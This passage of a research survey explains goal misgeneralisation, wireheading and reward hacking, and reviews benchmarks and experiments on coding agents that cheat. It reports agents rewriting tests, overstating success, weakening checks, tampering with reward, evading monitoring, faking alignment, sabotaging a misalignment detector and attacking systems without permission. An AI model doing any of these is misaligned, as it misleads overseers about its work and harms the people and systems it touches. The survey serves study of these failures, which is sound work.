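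Lang's group tried both methods with a simulated human in two versions of each example. Standard training missed the best policy in all four cases, while training with the correct model of the human found it in three. Those were both NumPy cases, as the theory predicts, and one CUDA case, which the researchers attribute to luck.

They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. If the observations are noisy but don't permanently hide anything, feedback from a human who reasons correctly about probabilities is still enough to determine the returns. But real people don't hold probabilities for every possible state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore represents a person's belief by a short list of features of the behaviour, and attributes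 feedback to the behaviour the person believes took place. This work is also theoretical. A more direct remedy, where practical, is to let people inspect some runs in full.

### Agents that alter their own inputs

A system might also change what its own sensors report. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

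- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations. It sets the box to show the maximum reward.
- A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by a sequence of observations. It uses the box if that produces the sequence sooner than real work.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It uses the box to make its observations predictable.
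- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It avoids constant use of the box, because the box's output teaches it nothing about the world outside.

The reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box only when it is fairly sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 per step without the box, it starts by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is 0.67. If it expects 0.9, it starts by the time that probability is 0.91. Ring and Orseau also argue that when other things in the world can rewrite the agent's program, the agent will, under some conditions, behave just like one whose only aim is to survive, because once its reward is secure, only a change to its program can take the reward away.

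They argue for these claims but don't prove them formally. The exception also has little practical use, since a designer who wants parcels delivered can't use an agent whose only goal is to learn.

The usual reply is that an agent should value states of the world instead of sensor readings. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends a version in which the agent applies its objective to a model of its environment. A delivery robot of this kind would use its model to predict that faking the camera's picture will leave the parcels in the van, so it would give that plan no value. This works only if the robot judges plans by its present model. If it valued its own future belief that the parcels had arrived, it would again have a reason to fake the picture.

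The paper accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures anyway. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This is a fair answer for occasional mistakes, but an agent that compares many plans will tend to choose one that its model overrates, as in the optimiser's curse. That plan could be one that corrupts the agent's sensors in a way the model doesn't capture.

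Specifying the right states is harder. If people teach the robot what counts as a delivery by judging camera pictures, "the parcel is at the right door" and "the camera shows the parcel at the right door" fit every example equally well. The camera's picture is itself a state of the world, so telling the robot to value states doesn't determine which of the two it learns. As in the CUDA example, more feedback of the same kind won't help. The designers need some cases in which the camera is wrong and somebody has checked the door.

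Even an agent with an accurate model and an objective that concerns the right states can have a reason to disable its own sensors. Suppose the plant's system can disconnect its alarm. If its objective is to hear no alarms, it will do so. If its objective concerns the plant itself and correctly sets the cost of damage at 10, it will keep the alarm, because responding to it lowers the expected cost from 0.1 to 0.064 per period. But if the objective sets the cost of damage at 5, the system would never stop the plant after an alarm. The alarm would then be worthless to it, and saving the alarm's electricity would be reason enough to disconnect it.

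## Why can a system learn the wrong goal from a correct objective?

In the last section, "the parcel is at the right door" and "the camera shows the parcel at the right door" fitted every training example equally well. The same ambiguity can arise even when the score is correct and the camera is perfect. On the estate in the first section, every parcel was addressed to a blue door, so the score didn't determine whether the robot would learn to follow the house numbers or the colour.

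Which rule the robot learns then depends on the learning method. Any such method picks up some rules more readily than others, even when they earn the same reward. Researchers call this tendency the method's *inductive bias*. A patch of blue is easier to pick out of a camera image than a house number, so the robot may well learn the colour. The company can't tell from deliveries on the estate which of the two the robot has learned.

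After a distribution shift, such as a move to a street where the only blue door belongs to somebody else, the two goals require different actions. The robot's deliveries there would score nothing, but training is over, so the score no longer affects its behaviour.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives, in a footnote, a simple way to tell goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. A system that hacks its reward scores well on the specified objective, whereas one that has learned the wrong goal scores badly on it.

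### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They formalise this by comparing two explanations of the behaviour. It might come from an *agent*, which pursues a goal, or from a *device*, which follows a fixed rule linking observations to actions without aiming at anything. They average the probability of the observed behaviour over many possible goals for the agent and many possible rules for the device. If the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the behaviour more probable than the device explanation does, they classify it as goal misgeneralisation.

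Langosco's group tested this on simulated routes through a small grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal. Some routes led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. These routes were millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Other routes wandered at random until they happened to meet a memorised path. The device explanation fitted these about 14 times better, so they counted as failures of capability. The method is hard to use in larger environments because, as they concede, choosing a sensible range of goals is generally difficult and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

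Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without these probabilities. They call a system capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it perform the task well, and they call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does what that goal requires. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task but behaves consistently with some other goal instead. This definition also covers language models. However, the same behaviour can be consistent with many goals, so applying the definition may show that a system has the wrong goal but not which goal it has.

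### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco's group was the first to show experimentally that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct objective, using simple video games in which a program generates the levels. They trained most of their agents from scratch on 100,000 levels, then changed one feature of the levels for testing.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
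| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

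In CoinRun, the agent has to dodge enemies and obstacles, and only the coin gives a reward. The agent kept its skill at dodging in the test levels, where the coin was in a different position. The 100,000 training levels varied in many ways, but never in the position of the coin, and the other variation didn't prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it far less often, and more randomisation reduced the failure further. Even with no randomisation, the agent picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that the agent ignores the coin.

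The problem was harder to fix in the maze. Langosco's group let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region in the top right corner, and trained agents with regions of different sizes. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze. But agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner had stopped being a perfect guide well before then.

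In the game with keys and chests, the wrong goal, collecting keys, never matched the reward perfectly. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Collecting every key was a good strategy while keys were scarce. When they were plentiful, half were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because it came across keys more often than it opened chests, which made progress towards keys easier to learn from.

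### Which goal did the agent learn?

The CoinRun levels ended in a tall wall, so the agent might have learned either to "run right" or to "run to the wall". Langosco's group tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through it, as expected if it had learned to "run right".

The result was different for another part of the same agent, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to adjust the *actor*, the part that chooses the actions. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent passed through, so an agent that acted to maximize it would have stopped at the wall or gone back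 to it.

The designers rewarded the coin, but the critic learned to value the wall and the actor learned to go right. This is a problem for attempts to infer a system's goal from the part that estimates value. Correcting the critic also might not be enough, since the actor can learn a proxy for whatever the critic has learned.

In the yellow-line maze, the designers rewarded the agent for reaching the line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem. This was wrong if the designers cared about lines and right if they cared about yellow things. The training reward was correct in either case, because training never required telling the two apart. Designers may well not have decided which they care about until such a case comes up.

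### A misleading partner and a needless question

Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It receives a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each mistake. In training, the agent always had a partner that knew the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. In testing, the researchers substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collecting negative rewards. An agent with the intended goal would have abandoned the partner after a few mistakes and tried other orders.

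The same agent also shows what a failure of capability looks like. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it simply got stuck.

The other case is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Researchers prompted it with worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y, in which the model asks the user for any values it needs. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent with both "ask for what is missing" and "ask something, then answer".

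Gopher's mistake briefly irritates the user, while the agent with the bad partner does worse than if it had stood still. The word "goal" also seems to fit the agent better, because it keeps following its partner through a whole game, whereas Gopher may just have continued a pattern. In the forum discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the people involved said that language models in strange circumstances still looked competent in some respects, but behaved so oddly that it was hard to attribute any simple goal to them. The same person accepted that systems didn't yet usually stay competent in strange circumstances, but expected this to change as they became more general.

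Larger cases are harder to diagnose. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, would competently answer questions about how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a conjecture by Shah's group that this was goal misgeneralisation rather than a flaw in the reward, and calls the example speculative. To settle the question, we would need to know how the people who rated answers in training would have scored these, because high scores would mean the reward was at fault.

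### Why rare cases may not correct the goal

Suppose the training estate has 1,000 streets, and on 10 of them the blue door isn't the addressed one. A robot earns 1 on a street where it delivers every parcel and 0 where it delivers none. A robot that follows the house numbers averages 1, and a robot that follows the colour averages 0.99. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at the robot that follows the colour. In a new town where the blue door is wrong on 90% of streets, that robot averages 0.1.

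Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a situation, such as one street, a *level*. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a regret of more than C, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return under the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in use, and ε the distance from the optimum at which training may stop. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that on all other levels any policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in use and has a regret there of more than β × C.

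The theorem shows only that such a policy satisfies the training objective. Whether training finds that policy depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem does not account for.

The proposed remedy is to replace the average with the worst case. In *minimax expected regret*, an imagined adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and training looks for the policy that keeps this worst-case regret lowest. The adversary would pick one of the 10 awkward streets for the robot that follows the colour, giving it a regret of 1, while the robot that follows the numbers has no regret on any street. If training again stops within 0.01 of the best result, it can't stop at the robot that follows the colour.

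Because the policy can see which level it is on, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level. Its average regret is then also at most ε over any mixture of levels, so the guarantee covers a new town, which is another such mixture.

Worst-case return would be a poor substitute for worst-case regret here. If floods make one street impassable, every robot earns 0 there, so all robots have the same worst-case return and training would not favor the one that follows the numbers. Regret is the best possible return minus the robot's actual return. Both are 0 on the flooded street, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

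### Where the methods fell short

No practical method finds the true worst case, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximations. They built three small grid-worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys and opens chests. They compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random, with methods that store levels where regret seems high and train on them more often. The most flexible of these methods, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to produce similar ones.

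In two of the worlds, ordinary training generalised correctly only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total. In the world with the dish, it needed about 1%. In CoinRun, 2% helped a lot, so these results suggest that no particular share is safe in general. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so with even less.

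The methods worked poorly when distinguishing levels were too rare. A method that can only replay levels must first encounter a distinguishing level before it can replay it. When there were no distinguishing levels at all, even ACCEL failed unless its edits could create them.

Estimating regret was the other weak point, because it requires knowing how well the best policy would do. The practical estimate was the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level, minus its current average. In the world with keys and chests, an agent that wasted time on useless keys rarely got a high return, so the estimate was too low on the levels where its true regret was high. ACCEL did worse there than drawing levels at random. When the researchers supplied each level's true maximum return, calculated separately, ACCEL generalised well in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was a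 distinguishing one.

The approach also requires that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they find them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. Either condition may not hold outside a grid-world. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such corner cases. An adversary that searches for high regret would then also find levels where the reward is faulty and train the system on them.

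They hope the method will improve as AI does, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare cases. That seems plausible for the search, but a more capable adversary would not correct a faulty reward.

### When no training case separates the goals

If the addressed door is blue on every street available for training, following the colour has no regret on any of them, so an adversary cannot pick a street that would produce regret. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this *goal-environment ambiguity* in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution used in training.

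They add a second condition, that the objectives *substantially diverge*, meaning that under some other distribution, every policy that is best by the wrong objective is very bad by the right one. Their lemma covers any training strategy that might produce any of the agents that are optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between two substantially divergent objectives, such a strategy may produce an agent that misgeneralises.

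The proof uses an agent that is optimal by the wrong objective everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal by the right objective throughout training, so the strategy might produce it. But it does very badly by the right objective somewhere outside training because of the divergence.

This lemma is close to a restatement of the problem, and it shows only that training may produce the wrong goal, not how likely that is. Real training methods favour some agents over others that do equally well, and this inductive bias can favour the goal the designers wanted. For example, InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions in English, but it also followed instructions in French. "Follow instructions" and "follow instructions in English" fitted the training about equally well, and the model learned the broader goal. Still, the lemma implies that performance in training alone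 can't assure us that a system has learned the intended goal.

Friedl and colleagues use it to study honesty. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

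Adding subtle bugs to the training data helps only if the answers are marked more accurately than the engineer could mark them unaided, for instance because the researchers planted the bugs themselves. If the engineer marks them wrong in a way the system can predict, training resolves the ambiguity in favour of the wrong goal, because agreeing with the engineer is rewarded more than being right. Under the paper's assumptions, every agent that is optimal in training then gives the engineer's answer.

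### A better model of the world can serve the wrong goal

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that robustness requires a kind of understanding of the environment. An agent that keeps its regret low under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a *causal model* of its environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others and how strongly, and it predicts what happens when somebody intervenes from outside.

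Suppose the delivery robot decides each morning whether to put a rain cover over the parcels. Its barometer falls before rain, so covering the parcels when the barometer is low works well. If somebody turns the needle by hand, the rule fails, even though the weather hasn't changed. A robot that can adjust when told that the needle was moved must in some way distinguish things that cause rain from things that merely accompany it.

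The proof extracts the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose that using the cover reduces the robot's reward by 1 and wet parcels reduce it by 4, so the cover is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 1/4. If something forced a share q of all days to be dry, the chance of rain would fall from p to p(1 − q). If an optimal robot stops using the cover when q passes 0.5, then p × 0.5 = 0.25, so p is 0.5. Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all environments of the kind they consider, all the probabilities and causal links that bear on the agent's objective can be worked out from enough decisions of this sort. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

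The theorem applies only when the agent is told what has changed and its decisions don't affect the parts of the world that its objective depends on. These conditions fit a weather forecaster much better than a robot that moves parcels. Friedl and colleagues mention later work that partly removes the second condition.

For goal misgeneralisation, the most important restriction is that the objective is known and never changes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their main result, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy under any of these shifts for any given objective, including a wrong one. A robot that looks for blue doors will find them in more conditions if it has an accurate model of how paint, light and fog affect its camera. This is why improving a system's model of the world can make its results worse, as the first section mentioned.

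A very capable system might also understand what its designers wanted, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that the system doesn't choose its goals based on that understanding. Training favors goals that lead to good performance and fit the training process's own biases, and an unintended goal can do both. This seems right but incomplete. If the system has learned to do what people mean by their instructions, understanding people better will help it do so. The effect of greater understanding therefore depends on the goal the system already has.

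### Does more varied training solve the problem?

Varied training works for the differences it covers. Moving the coin in a few percent of training levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent's behavior. Searching for levels with high regret can also uncover cases that no designer thought of, as long as the level generator can produce them.

Varied training can't cover every case, and some of the gaps are hard to close. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that many real tasks require resources, so training on a wider range of tasks could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. Variety doesn't break this correlation between gathering resources and earning reward, because it holds across many real tasks and not just in one training environment. To separate the resource goal from the intended one, developers would have to include enough tasks in which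 gathering resources is pointless or reduces reward.

However varied the training tasks are, the goal "make the recorded reward high" also fits them. Training uses the reward that somebody or something records, so this goal never does worse in training than the intended one, and no training example can count against it unless someone corrects the record. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore says that reward tampering, where a system interferes with the process that rewards it, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. A system might not learn this goal, though, since "collect the coin" may be much easier to learn.

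Developers also can't test a system in every situation. For example, they can't safely give it real control over a power grid to see what it does.

More varied training therefore reduces the problem rather than just moving it elsewhere. Each correlation it breaks rules out a set of wrong goals, and the most common situations are usually the easiest to include. But the remaining failures are concentrated in cases that nobody has tested, so a low failure rate in testing is weak evidence about them. This matters much more if those cases include opportunities for serious harm than if they resemble the mouse's maze.

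For cases that can't be included in training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to research on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with some penalty for asking. The robot would ring the depot before delivering on an unfamiliar street. This relies on the robot noticing that the street is unfamiliar, which it may not do if it goes by door colour and the street has one blue door like all the others.

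## How do today's language-model agents respond to flawed objectives?

A language-model *agent* can read files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next, often for hours without supervision. This gives it many more options than the CoinRun agent in the last section, which could only run and jump. When a language-model agent writes more code than anyone can review, its specified objective is in practice to pass a set of automated tests. Those tests are a proxy for the intended objective, and the agent can often open the file that contains them.

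### How often do agents exploit a flawed test?

One way to detect cheating is to give agents tasks they cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the description implies 2. Agents had instructions to follow the description over the tests, so any agent that passed had violated its instructions.

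When Zhong and colleagues altered one test per task, GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks based on short programming puzzles and 76% of those based on real software projects. In another version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so no ordinary program could pass both. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the software-project tasks. Claude models mostly cheated by changing the tests, which the instructions forbade, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

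*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger programming jobs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature. The written description also required the features to work in combination, which a second, hidden set of tests checked. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group some records, while a hidden test would combine the two operations. The *reward hacking gap* is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

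Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap for Anthropic's Claude Code was about 43 to 48 percentage points. Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though the fit is loose (R² = 0.21).

Both of these benchmarks detect exploits from a program's test results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead examines the steps agents take. Thaman gave 13 models tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, that they could do honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Software then checked the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as using answers left in a nearby folder or skipping a required step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0%, OpenAI's o3 had 11.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest, at 13.9%.

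The widest range of rates comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates, from 0.7% to 9.5%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for more models, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg reports the same lowest and highest rates. Gray Swan's announcement doesn't list GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two sets of figures may come from slightly different versions of the results.

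According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. If a model behaves the same way every time it meets a given scenario, the five runs provide little more information than one, and a single scenario accounts for 4 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance could easily explain its difference from GPT-6.2 Astra, but not its difference from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

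### Why the rates can't be compared

The same model's cheating rate can vary widely with the prompt. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. One of the loose prompts asked agents to follow the description *and* pass all the tests, which was impossible, so they had to disobey part of it. But a prompt that didn't mention passing the tests also produced a rate above 85%. The agents did receive reports of failed tests and up to ten attempts, so they may have inferred that they were supposed to pass the tests.

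Strict wording helped less in other cases. With it, o3 still cheated on 33% of the same puzzles, and GPT-5's rate on the contradictory software tasks fell only from 66% to 54%. The testing organisation METR had even less success with instructions in 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for one task. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and between 70% and 95% with four others. It was highest with the prompt that asked for only methods the task's designer probably intended.

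The benchmarks also count different things:

| | What counts as an exploit | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the description | GPT-5: 1% to 76% under strict prompts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Any shortfall on hidden tests compared with visible ones | Worst gaps: 21 points on small programs, 100 on large ones |
| Thaman | One of six patterns in the record of a run | 0% to 13.9% |
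| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task, or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% |

Zhao's measure is the broadest. His group counts any gap as gaming, because the description says that the features must work together. But an agent can try to follow the description and still write two features that fail in combination, as human programmers often do. Some of the gap is certainly cheating. For example, one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The size of the gap doesn't show how much of it is cheating.

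Thaman's software flags an agent that reads an answer file nobody had mentioned or forbidden. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent frees storage space by deleting a file another team is using. Deleting the file is harmful and careless, but quite different from fitting a program to its tests.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

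Thaman's 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 is weak evidence of how its successors behave elsewhere. Rogero cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. He also cites an analysis by Cursor, a maker of programming tools, in which an auditing model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution rather than worked one out in 63% of its successful runs on another benchmark.

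The behaviour also occurs outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined records of people using coding agents for real work. According to Rogero, it often found agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and it rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe. This kind of figure is probably the most useful for someone deciding whether to trust an agent, because it comes from real use rather than from a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

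### Does capability make agents cheat more?

Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In Zhong's tests, they generally did, but the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor also found more cheating in more capable models, except among GPT models. Zhao's group found the opposite, with smaller gaps for stronger models. METR detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same set-up.

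Much of this conflict could come from differences in the tasks, because a stronger model may cheat less than a weaker one on ordinary tasks but more on impossible ones. Suppose an agent cheats only if it can't solve a task honestly, notices an exploit, and is willing to use it. Say a weaker model can't honestly solve 60% of ordinary tasks and notices an exploit in 20% of those cases, while a stronger model can't honestly solve 10% and notices an exploit in 80%. If both are willing to use the exploits they notice half the time, the weaker model cheats on 6% of ordinary tasks and the stronger one on 4%. Neither can solve an impossible task honestly, so on those tasks the weaker model cheats 10% of the time and the stronger one 40%.

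Zhong's tasks are impossible to solve honestly, so a more skilled model still can't do so, but its skill can help it find an exploit. Zhao's measure includes honest failures, which become rarer as models become more skilled. Both results are roughly what one would expect from the study designs. This reasoning is too simple in one respect, because agents also take shortcuts on tasks they could do honestly. In one of Thaman's runs, o3 copied answers from a nearby folder in two steps, while the honest route takes about eight.

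An agent's willingness to exploit a flawed objective seems to depend mostly on its training. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally capable, completing 88.5% and 87.9% of tasks, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, and R1-Zero's was 13.9%.

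Thaman reads this as strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more exploits. He adds that the two models' later training differs as a whole, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The Claude 4.5 models were also trained with reinforcement learning, as one part of a broader programme, and had the lowest exploit rates. The method probably matters less than what the training rewarded and what else it included.

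Even a low exploit rate can rise when tasks get harder. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks with the same exploits available, raising the median length of an honest solution from 12 steps to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's increase alone could be due to chance, but chance can't explain an increase in all 13 models.

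Rates also jumped when Thaman chained five steps instead of four. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader compares it with data the agent can't see. He suggests that this uncertainty makes shortcuts more attractive.

### Does the model follow the grader or the user?

A model that exploits a flawed objective may be taking the quickest route it finds, or it may have learned to aim for whatever earns a high score. Counting exploits doesn't distinguish these cases. The goal "make the recorded reward high" fits any training data, however varied, as discussed in the previous section. Researchers call a model with that goal *reward-seeking*.

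Ordinary observation can't show whether a model seeks reward or serves users, because users and graders usually want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates these motives by changing what a model believes users want and what it believes the grader rewards. Suppose a model comes to believe that users want short answers and that the grader rewards long ones. It should write briefly if it serves users and at length if it seeks reward. Swapping the two beliefs should then reverse the length of its answers, whereas a model that writes long answers merely out of habit would keep writing them.

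Højmark's group, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained o3 further on assumptions about what users, developers and the grader preferred. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured the grader's preferences over conflicting human instructions, and increasingly so as training progressed.

That trend is more worrying than the preference itself because it suggests that reinforcement learning was creating the preference. But the researchers had to plant the beliefs. In ordinary use, an agent may have only a vague idea of how its work would be scored, or no reason to think it will be scored at all. The experiment shows which side o3 takes when it clearly understands both, and a coding agent that can read its tests is often close to that situation.

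### How far does the habit spread?

A flawed reward can cause odd behavior well beyond the training it was designed for. According to Rogero, OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" style, but it also happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI used some of the resulting answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins excessively.

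A more serious concern is that a model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to do other bad things. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They took a pretrained model, gave it hints about how to manipulate rewards, and trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things it had not been trained to do. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary bad actors, and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it tried to weaken a tool for detecting misalignment.

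Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks. MacDiarmid's group also compared training runs with different instructions. The model became far more misaligned when the instructions strictly forbade cheating than when they allowed it, so the amount of cheating doesn't by itself determine how far the misconduct spreads.

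The hints limit what the experiment shows about ordinary training, where a model has to find exploits without help. But the experiment does show that misconduct can spread this widely without anyone rewarding it directly.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, apparently to cheat on the test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The following month, Anthropic published an experiment on whether rewarding a model for cheating could lead to misconduct on that scale. Anthropic trained a model the size of its large Opus models on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were exploitable, and compared it with the same model before this training.

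In simulations partly based on real incidents, the trained model attacked systems without permission to get the answers to its test. In one case it did so after describing the target as real. The comparison model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and try to evade monitoring. But when there was no clear grader and nothing to gain, it appeared aligned. Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research, or collect reward beyond its current task.

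Anthropic tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Comparing the model with an earlier version can't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effect of much more reinforcement learning. A better comparison would be a model trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. The environments were also deliberately chosen for their flaws, to approximate what training might look like if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

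### Why did one model go bad everywhere and the other only where it was graded?

One explanation is that when the instructions forbid cheating but the reward encourages it, the model learns to disobey, and that may carry over to other kinds of disobedience. The effect of permitting cheating in MacDiarmid's experiment supports this. The explanation fits the broad misalignment found in 2025 rather well, but it fits the narrower result of 2026 only if training there linked cheating less closely to disobedience, and there is no direct evidence for that.

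A second explanation is the amount of training. Pretending to be aligned, or plotting with an imaginary criminal, brings no reward on a programming task, so longer training towards reward could remove such behaviour and leave only what increases reward. Højmark's finding that o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training went on fits this explanation, though o3 is a different company's model.

The starting model could also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes work with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking in Qwen 3 models through reinforcement learning. When they instead fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended the behavior to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

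Perhaps the two results differ less than they appear to. After training on human feedback, the 2025 model also behaved well in some settings and badly in others. A reward-seeking model has a reason to behave well in any test that looks as though it might be scored. Anthropic's researchers say their 2026 model's misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary alignment evaluations. If a model behaves well where no grader is visible, it may have no bad aims there, or it may suspect a hidden grader that rewards good behaviour.

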